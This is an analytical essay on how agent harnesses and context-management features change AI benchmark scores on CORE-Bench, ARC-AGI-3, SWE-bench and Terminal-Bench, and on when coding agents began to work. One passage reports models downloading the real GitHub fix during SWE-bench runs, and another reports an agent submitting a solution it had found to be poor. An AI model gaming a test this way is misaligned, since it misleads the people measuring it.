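| Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 77.8% |

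Compared with their better CORE-Agent scores, Sonnet 4 gained 13 points and Sonnet 4.5 gained 18, while Opus 4.1 lost 9 and fell from first of the four models to last. That loss is only four tasks, with one run per setting, and there is no loss if the comparison uses the high-reasoning run, so it is safer to say that Opus 4.1 did not gain than that it got worse.

The two Opus models give a real example of the invented two-by-two table from the first section. With the high-reasoning scores, the old model scores 42.2% in either harness, and so does the new model in the old harness. Only the new model, Opus 4.5, in the new harness, Claude Code, scores 77.8%, so the whole gain comes from the interaction between model and harness. With the other CORE-Agent scores, changing either part alone lowers the score by 9 points, and changing both raises it by 27. Neither Opus 4.5 nor Claude Code alone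 should be credited with solving the benchmark.

HAL wasn't sure why this happened but offered two hypotheses. The Claude 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The first doesn't explain why Sonnet 4 also gained. If the second were right, Opus 4.5 should do better without the instructions, but it scored only 33.3% in HAL's general-purpose harness, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. That harness differs from CORE-Agent in other ways too, so the low score doesn't rule out the second hypothesis.

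Either way, the assumption of loose coupling had failed. HAL said it would consider looking for harnesses that suit particular models. It also noted that developers who can train a model for their own harness have an advantage over outside harness builders.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 raises a harder problem, because the model's developer provided the helpful part of the harness as a feature of its service. The benchmark belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop. Each environment is a small game with several levels, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, click on a cell or sometimes undo a move, and it has to discover for itself what these actions do and how to win.

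The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level by how efficiently the agent played:

level score = (human's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If a good human player needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the human is capped. An agent can therefore finish every game and still score badly if it takes too many actions, so the score is not a pass rate. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

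ARC Prize chose to run official tests with what it called no harness, though in practice it used a minimal one with a short prompt and no tools. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, such a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while in another the score stayed at 0%. The foundation concluded that engineered harnesses don't transfer to unfamiliar games and that scores achieved with them mostly reflect their builders' ingenuity. The results were uneven, but that conclusion seems a little strong, since the game with the large gain wasn't one of the three.

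### What the Provider Adapter supplies

Current models write private reasoning before each visible reply. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries the visible reply forward, so the model can leave itself notes, but not the private reasoning. If a model works out on its twelfth move that one key rotates a shape, it has to work this out again on the thirteenth unless it put it in its reply.

Five weeks before it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. It changed both behaviours with two settings in its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in the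 conversation, and *compaction* summarises a long conversation, as Codex does, instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the two settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses these features. The retained reasoning is opaque, meaning that ARC Prize passes it back to the provider without being able to read it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published at the model's launch on 3 September 2026, gives these scores on the semi-private set, 55 games that the public can't see:

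| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known pair, 62.7% and 99.9%, compares the best score in each harness and so mixes two effort settings. At maximum effort, the adapter adds 36 points, and at low effort it adds 80. With the adapter, Astra does about equally well at every setting, even with the reasoning effort set to none. The adapter runs were also cheaper throughout, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000, so the gain didn't come from spending more. (ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences in the table may be luck.)

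The adapter alone isn't enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and reached only 38.3%. The model also made a large difference in the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%. Working out how much of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the model and how much from the adapter would require running Sol with the adapter on the same games.

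### Which score is like for like?

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the one to compare across developers. For that figure, every model gets the same small interface and all the information needed to win, and must choose what to write down. The foundation also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. Provider features differ between companies, so a ranking of adapter scores would compare each model together with its developer's software. ARC Prize's testing policy says the two harnesses are used to answer different questions, and the foundation now reports scores from both.

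OpenAI objects that an identical harness isn't necessarily neutral. It trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something they learned to rely on. HAL had the same problem earlier, when its common harness lowered Opus 4.5's score much more than Opus 4.1's. The Standard harness gives every model the same setup, but its scores may understate some models' abilities more than others'.

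OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. In a footnote, the company disclosed the two changed settings and said that they don't specifically target the benchmark. But its results table listed the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both measured with the Standard harness.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised that comparison and admitted that the outlet had initially repeated it. It argued that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. It said that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also conceded that any developer can switch on the documented features the adapter uses, which weakens the distinction between system and model a good deal.

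The same article quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse companies of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. A draft of the announcement gave Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, 98.6%, but OpenAI replaced it with the 99.9% from high effort. That change hardly affects the claim, since every adapter score is above 96%. The mismatched comparison with other models is a more serious fault. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model a general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic in a way the real world isn't.

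### Is context management part of the model?

One can argue that it is, because customers get retained reasoning and compaction from the same company and through the same API as the model, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them. Turning them off tests the weights in a setup that OpenAI doesn't recommend.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning began as outside software wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI developed the idea internally and eventually released it as a model, o1. Few people would now subtract o1's reasoning from its score. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will keep moving behind the API. It also acknowledges that a model might already be using tools there, where ARC Prize can't see them, so even a Standard score may partly reflect the provider's software.

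There is also a case for counting these features as part of the harness. When ARC Prize switched them off, the score fell by 36 points with the same weights. OpenAI could improve its compaction next year without training a new model, and "GPT-6 Astra" would then score higher under the same name. The same job counts as harness work in SWE-agent and in Codex, where a newer arrangement described in OpenAI's announcement lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones. It would be odd for a function to become part of the model by moving from Codex to the API.

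Retained reasoning is the more difficult of the two features because OpenAI hides the raw reasoning, so an outside developer can't save it without OpenAI's help. But that is a restriction on access, and anyone could write a harness that keeps the reasoning of a model with public weights.

If "model" means the weights, the second answer is better. The 99.9% score is still good evidence of what Astra can do, since both features were already in OpenAI's products and weren't built for these games. But the record should name the adapter along with Astra.

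The milestone's date can depend on whether context management counts as part of the model or part of the harness. At a 95% threshold, if it counts as part of the model, a model reached the milestone on 3 September 2026. If it counts as part of the harness, and the milestone requires a model to succeed in the Standard harness, Astra didn't reach it at launch and the milestone had no date yet. At 50%, both answers give 3 September, because Astra scores above 50% in either harness. At 35%, the first answer gives 29 July, when OpenAI published Sol's 38.3%, and the second gives 3 September. Sol's score is from the public games, so it isn't strictly comparable.

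The latent date doesn't depend on who supplies the harness, and for the 95% threshold it may be earlier than any of these dates. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, an older model than Astra, and The Next Web mentions an Nvidia harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. How much these results show depends on which games the harnesses played, because ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. If a general harness gets the same result from Opus 5 on the hidden games, the latent date moves back to that model's release.

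## Does the harness matter? Swapping it while the model stays fixed

The CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 results attracted attention because the gaps were so large, so they can't show how much a harness usually matters. Several groups have compared larger sets of models and harnesses, and their conclusions look incompatible. Some find that the harness matters about as much as the model, while others find that changing the harness alters the results little more than rerunning the same agent does.

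### Studies that find large effects

The broadest data come from HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, which typically tested each model on a benchmark in two harnesses. One was a specialist, built for that benchmark, and the other was a generalist in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models with a regression of this form:

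log-odds of accuracy = benchmark effect + *β* × log(cost) + (model effect or harness effect)

The benchmark and the cost alone accounted for about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Gundlach and colleagues then refitted the equation with an effect for each model and, separately, with an effect for each harness. The harness effects improved the fit more.

Two features of this design make the harness look more important relative to the model. First, stronger models usually cost more, so the cost term absorbs part of the difference between them and weaker ones. The regression therefore measures how much accuracy a user gets for the money rather than how capable the agent is. Second, most of HAL's harnesses served only one benchmark, so harness effects can vary by benchmark. Each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks, which averages out differences such as being good at scientific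 code and bad at web browsing.

In the same analysis, a specialist harness sometimes matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with two years of progress in models, because the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. But a modest difference in accuracy can produce so large a saving. If spending ten times as much raises accuracy by only 5 points, a harness that adds 10 points is equivalent to a 100-fold saving. The comparison also uses the best runs in each harness, which may come from different models.

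All of these results depend on using HAL's generalist harness as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the other harnesses would look far better still against a baseline with no tools. They describe the work as a first pass in which Claude Opus did the data analysis under their direction.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a similar picture. Merrill et al. (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*, describe 89 hard tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal, each with its own tests. *How good is your harness?* presents a statistical method for dividing the variation in agents' scores between models and harnesses, and finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. It also finds that some harnesses suit some models better than others. Scores quoted in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) show what that looks like for two models:

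| | Terminus-2 | Terminus-Kira | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 74.7% | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 74.8% | 6.3 |

Gemini leads by almost 6 points in one harness and ties in the other. Terminus-Kira's builders had tuned it for Opus 4.6, which probably explains why Opus gained more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* also finds that score gaps between harnesses on this benchmark are mostly well above the reported standard errors. But it warns against crediting the harness alone, because the agents still need a model that can plan, write and debug code.

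Starace ran a controlled experiment on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The experiment tested five models in each of three harnesses. The first was a simple loop, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. At the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

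That 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. The fault mainly affected the two more elaborate harnesses, so counting those attempts as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools: a web browser, where the others had a search tool and a text editor. Starace ran every model with its private reasoning switched off, which may have made a harness with a planning step more useful than usual.

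The boldest claim is in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, where Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. It concerns long tasks and leading models of similar ability. In that setting, they argue, changing the harness often moves the score as much as changing the model does, or more. They define two variances:

HV(*m*) = variance of *S*(*m*, *h*) over harnesses, with model *m* fixed

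MV(*h*) = variance of *S*(*m*, *h*) over models, with harness *h* fixed

The thesis fails if the average MV turns out larger than the average HV. To test it, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

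The "improved" harness compresses the context, simplifies the tool descriptions and retries failed tool calls. The "full" one adds checks after every step and can roll back to an earlier state. The average HV is 7.8 times the average MV. Changing the harness moves the score by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moves it by 2.5 to 5.

### Studies that find small effects

METR usually runs models in one of two fairly plain harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one. Users of METR's time horizons have wondered whether commercial coding products would do much better, so in February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with those from its own harnesses.

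METR estimated the uncertainty using bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data with repeats. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed.

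The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because their makers designed them for a person who checks in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 discovered at the last of four planned steps that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

Neither result shows that the harnesses are equal. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had adapted to this kind of work. METR thought that model might do better in Codex, but doubted that its time horizon would more than double. A gain just short of doubling would still be big enough to change a milestone's date.

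Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much results vary when the same model is rerun in the same harness, which most earlier comparisons did not do. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. They used two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified: the 45 hardest, and 447 of the rest, of which 445 could be scored. For each pair of runs on the hard tasks, they counted how many tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. They also scored the overlap between the files the agent edited in each run, where 1 means exactly the same files.

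| Difference between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| Harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

No harness reliably won a particular set of tasks. For two models with reruns, Liu and Han looked at the tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both rounds. The same harness won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on the other seven.

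The equal figures of 13% don't prove that harnesses have no effect, because 45 tasks are too few to detect any but a very large one. The larger set, on which four models ran, gives better evidence. In eight of its twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code, a full commercial product, scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a harness with a single tool (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

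There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. 34 OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but falls just short of statistical significance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. On the larger set, the model's scores in those two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

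Costs varied more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode and succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with OpenCode's 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends a longer history, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

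Two smaller comparisons agree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9, 1.7 or 7.5 points, depending on the model, but many scores were above 95%, which left little room for a difference. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points.

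Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. That figure looks doubtful because, by their numbers, Goose with one of the models used only roughly 750 tokens per step, including everything the model read. A harness that resends its instructions and history at every step could hardly use so few, so Goose probably counts tokens differently. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the possible causes of the gap.

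### Poor harnesses and poor connections

The studies with large effects tend to include a harness poorly suited to the task, so they measure how much a poor harness lowers performance. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small SWE-bench Verified subset in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. Gundlach and colleagues use that generalist harness as the baseline for all their comparisons. The studies by METR and by Liu and Han instead compared harnesses that their builders had already made work well, so they measure how much a user gains by choosing among good ones.

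A simple harness can perform well, since mini-SWE-agent kept up with Claude Code. The minimal harness in Zhang and colleagues' grid may have been held back by the 50-step limit on every run rather than by its simplicity. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed far more than 50 steps on hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and such a limit favors a harness that gets more done per step.

But weak baselines explain only part of the difference. In the same grid, the full harness beat the improved one by about 5 points on average. Terminus-2 is also a serious harness, yet Opus 4.6 scored 12 points lower with it on Terminal-Bench.

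A good harness can also look poor if researchers connect it badly to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark on which changing the harness moves scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moves them by 29.4. But Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is about twice the spread between harnesses. Faulty adapters might also explain some of the 23.8-point spread among the six harnesses in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), although nobody has shown that they do.

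Most of the careful studies ran into a version of this problem. METR found that its scoring code rejected correct answers containing extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Dan and colleagues had to repair some of the benchmark's machine images before two of their three harnesses would install. In Starace's experiment, a fault outside the harnesses hid half of the largest gap.

Web access can also distort a comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Otherwise, a harness with a better web tool would have seemed better at programming.

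### Rerun noise

Most comparisons of harnesses rest on one run of each agent. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which an unchanged agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten reruns, depending on the agent. In their own data, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses differed by at most 0.2 points on its first run through the larger task set. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a difference that was significant on a standard test. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

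A rough formula shows how large a difference luck can produce. Suppose a fraction *f* of *n* tasks changes outcome between two runs, and each change is equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two pass rates then has a standard deviation of

√(*f* / *n*)

With *f* = 13% and 50 tasks, the standard deviation is about 5 points, so even a 10-point gap between two single runs isn't very surprising. The 8-point and 0-point gaps in Vats and Golev's study are therefore weak evidence about whether the harness matters. With 445 tasks and *f* = 7%, the standard deviation is 1.3 points, and an 8-point gap is hard to explain by chance.

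Applying the formula to Zhang and colleagues' grid, which has 100 tasks and two runs per cell, gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for the difference between two cells if *f* is 13%. The harness effects of 8.5 to 13 points are much larger than that, but most of the differences between models are not. Zhang and colleagues count six cases in which two models swap places when the harness changes, and take them as a sign that model and harness interact. With model scores this close, chance alone could produce several such swaps.

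The largest effects are far too big to be luck. They include a gap of 28 points over 86 questions with three attempts each, and a drop from 68% to 34%. But chance variation in single runs does explain many claimed differences of a few points. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises its harness as scoring 2.4 points higher than Claude Code.

### Cost, time limits and kinds of task

The two groups agree about cost more than they seem to. Liu and Han found that harnesses differed much more in cost than in pass rate. Dan and colleagues found the same, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. If harnesses mainly change the cost of solving a task, a regression that measures accuracy relative to price will find a large harness effect, while one that ignores price will find a small one. Controlling for price therefore probably explains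 part of the disagreement, but none of the studies has analyzed the same data with and without that control.

Time matters for a similar reason. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered their accuracy on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the models could do the work in Terminus-2 but had been running out of time. In the notation of the first section, the harness effect depended on *b*.

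Official entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard are not allowed to extend the time limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. Some of the large harness effects on that benchmark may therefore be differences in speed. The audit in *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Correcting them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking.

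The harness's effect also depends on the kind of task, though not simply because SWE-bench is unusual. Liu and Han tested one model on spreadsheet editing, where no two harnesses differed by more than 2 points, and on data analysis, where Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. A model can do all three kinds of task through a shell. GAIA's questions require the web, where the harness determines what the model can access, so a larger effect is to be expected.

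### The models in the comparison

As the first section noted, the harness looks more important when the models being compared are nearly equal. Five of these studies ran every model in every harness, so each one gives both the largest gap between harnesses for one model and the largest gap between models in one harness:

| Study | Largest gap between harnesses | Largest gap between models |
|---|---|---|
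| Zhang and colleagues | 13 | 5 |
| Vats and Golev | 8 | 10 |
| Dan and colleagues | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 14 | 60 |
| Starace, easier level | 23 | 62 |

The harness gaps vary by a factor of three and the model gaps by a factor of twelve. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were almost tied on a leaderboard, while Liu and Han's models range from a 35-billion-parameter model that runs on local hardware to Claude Opus 5.5. The two groups' results don't really contradict each other, because their ratios of harness gap to model gap differ mostly due to the models they chose.

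The shares of variance differ just as widely between studies. The formula from the first section attributes 88% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' nine scores to the harness and 3% to the model. Dan and colleagues analysed individual passes and failures, where most of the variation comes from the tasks and from luck, and attributed 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. The harness therefore explains about 30 times as much variation as the model in the first study, but only a ninth as much in the second. Both results are correct for the agents tested. Dating milestones usually involves comparing models released a year or more apart, so results from widely spaced models are more informative than results from models that nearly tie.

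Interaction between model and harness explains some of what is left. A harness that gains 9 points with one model and loses 9 with another has an average effect of zero, even though it changes both models' scores. OpenCode came close to that pattern in Liu and Han's data. Starace tested for interaction directly and found it in every version of his analysis, with a result that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. In the HAL data, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order on GAIA when the harness changed, compared with 50% if the order were random. Some of that reordering must be noise, but probably not all of it.

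The evidence suggests that a bad harness, or one badly connected to the benchmark, can lower a score by 20 to 50 points. Among good harnesses with enough time, the difference on coding tasks is usually under 5 points, though a particular pairing of model and harness occasionally gains or loses 8 to 14. The finding about good harnesses is based on fewer models than the first, and mostly on one benchmark.

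### Do stronger models need less harness?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its effect should shrink as models improve, and some evidence fits this. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues built a harness whose parts they could switch on and off separately, and ran four models in it, including three sizes of one family. A tool for keeping a written plan helped the weaker models succeed because it kept them working long enough to attempt an edit. It hardly changed the stronger models' accuracy but saved money by cutting out repeated checks. Special tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using a shell, while those that were good at it did as well without the tools, at lower cost.

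The most capable models Liu and Han tested were also the least sensitive to the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal result when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its shell, or used a release from a year earlier.

In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) looked for the same trend in results from Ramp, a business software company. Ramp had run 13 models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic one. Models with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to lose fewer points in the generic harness. Opus 5.5 gained 3.4 points, while GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the trend explains only about 30% of the variation, with a p-value of 0.051, and two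 models with nearly the same index score lost 9.8 and 0.8 points.

Starace predicted, before collecting any data, that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but he found the opposite on harder questions. On GAIA's easier level, the prediction held for Anthropic's models when faulty attempts were excluded. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model had the largest. On CORE-Bench, too, the newest model gained the most from Claude Code.

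Zhang and colleagues argue that no improvement in the model can replace the harness, because the harness determines what information the model receives and what is retained for later use. They note that Anthropic redesigned Claude Code's components as its models improved, rather than simply removing them. They also cite a project that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by changing only the harness. This result shows that harness changes can still improve a recent model's performance, but not that the gains are as large as they used to be.

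Starace's two levels suggest how both sides can be right. On any fixed set of tasks, models eventually improve enough to succeed in almost any harness, and the gap between harnesses closes. People then move on to harder tasks, where the gap may open again. Training can also remove the need for parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a checked edit command or a planning prompt. But it can't supply web access, a time limit or a place to keep notes beyond the context window. Fan and colleagues found that context management helped most when the window was small, chiefly because it kept runs from crashing.

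### Training a model inside one harness

A developer can also train part of a harness's benefit into the model. In reinforcement learning for coding, the model attempts tasks inside a harness, and training adjusts the weights to make the tool calls in successful attempts more likely. The model learns that harness's tool names, input formats and error messages, and how much of the history the harness is likely to keep. It can also learn habits that the harness used to enforce. If the instructions always told it to run the tests after an edit, and doing so led to success, it may keep running them in a harness that doesn't mention tests.

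A model trained on one harness should lose some ability when it moves to another. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on the records of one harness lost as much as 29 points in a different one. Models without that training varied far less between harnesses, so the loss can't be due mainly to the new harness being worse.

It is less clear how much this affects the models that companies sell. Like HAL, Gundlach and colleagues think that developers may gain from training a model for their own harness. They add that Anthropic can also adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, but say their data can't show a benefit. In Ramp's results, 12 of the 13 models did worse in the generic harness than in their developer's own. Such training would produce that result, but so would better harnesses. However, Opus 5.5 did not clearly do better in Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash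 solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, which was in the middle of its range in the other three. Perhaps large developers train their models in many harnesses, or perhaps the shell and file editor are similar enough in every harness that switching makes little difference.

To measure the effect, one needs the model from before and after the training, in the harness it trained in and in another one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scores are these:

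| | Home harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 33% |
| After training | 65% | 40% |

Training added 30 points in the model's home harness and 7 in the other harness, so 23 of the 30 points appear only in the home harness. If we compared the old and new models in the home harness, we would credit the new model with all 30 points, including whatever it learned from that harness. In the other harness, we would measure a much smaller advance and might date the milestone to a later release. Outsiders can sometimes test open models before and after training in both harnesses, but they usually can't do this for closed models because the developer sells only the trained version.

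## The claim that coding agents began to work in November 2025

Professional programmers mostly date the arrival of useful coding agents by their own work rather than by a benchmark, and many choose the last weeks of 2025. On 4 January 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 "in November" felt like an inflection point. In his view, gradual improvement had tipped the models "across an invisible capability line", and they could suddenly handle a lot of much harder coding problems.

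OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so only one of those models came out in November. Willison collects his posts on the subject under the tag *november-2025-inflection*, where he names GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 Codex, rather than GPT-5.2, alongside Opus 4.5.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, dated the change to December instead. In October 2025 he had called the hype about coding agents "exaggerated", according to the blog post *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026). In a passage that Willison reposted in February, Karpathy wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He credited the models, which he found more coherent and tenacious on long tasks.

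Martin Fowler, who writes about software development, dates the change to November in *November Inflection* (2026). He gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". The three best-known versions of the claim therefore differ on the month, the models, and whether a model alone caused the change.

Fowler also puts GPT-5.2 in November, on the same page where he quotes Willison's January post. He may well have taken the wrong date from that post. The error is small, but it suggests that these accounts of the same event aren't independent.

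None of the three gives a task set, a threshold or a success rate. They seem to use "work" to mean that a programmer can hand over a large task and expect something usable back. That makes the claim mostly about adoption, and it implies that people adopted the agents because the technology had just become good enough.

### Claude Code before November

The harness in Fowler's version was about a year old by then. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny says he joined Anthropic in September 2024 and started the program to learn the company's API. (The interviewer discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic.) Cherny ran it in a terminal so he wouldn't have to build a user interface. In an early test, he asked Claude what music he was listening to, and Claude wrote a short script to query his music player, an approach that hadn't occurred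 to him. Within weeks, much of the company was using the tool every day.

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, but it was not immediately popular. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, dates the first sharp rise in use to May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out. Cherny himself stopped writing code by hand in November. In late December, he reported in a post that Willison (2025) quoted that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written all his work from the previous thirty days, a total of 259 pull requests.

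Cherny says the slow start happened because the model wasn't ready. In *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he advises founders to build for the model of six months from now. According to WorkOS, a software company that presented another interview with him, Claude Code at first wrote perhaps 10–20% of his code, and the share grew as the models improved. He also thinks a new model usually wipes out the 10–20% gains people get from scaffolding.

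But he told Platformer that in 2024 his team believed there was a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do things that no product let it do. If so, the latent date was earlier than Claude Code, and people still needed a harness to use what the model could do.

Both accounts can be right if they refer to different tasks. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified in October 2024 with two tools and a loop. Most coding products then offered only line-by-line completion, so there was an overhang of capability they didn't use. On longer tasks, the model was the obstacle. Cherny recalls that early Claude Code ran for about 30 seconds before it went wrong, whereas by early 2026 he was letting agents run unattended for 10 to 30 minutes, and sometimes for hours.

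Cherny's earlier date should be discounted somewhat, since he runs the product and is describing its growth. His code is also fairly easy for agents. He says that coding is "solved" for the kind he does, in small and recent codebases, but that models still make mistakes in the big, complicated ones that some of his customers have.

The harness changed while the models improved. Cherny says that no part of Claude Code is more than six months old, because his team keeps rewriting it. If so, the November 2025 version had little in common with the February version, and the history alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

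### Looking for a jump in the measurements

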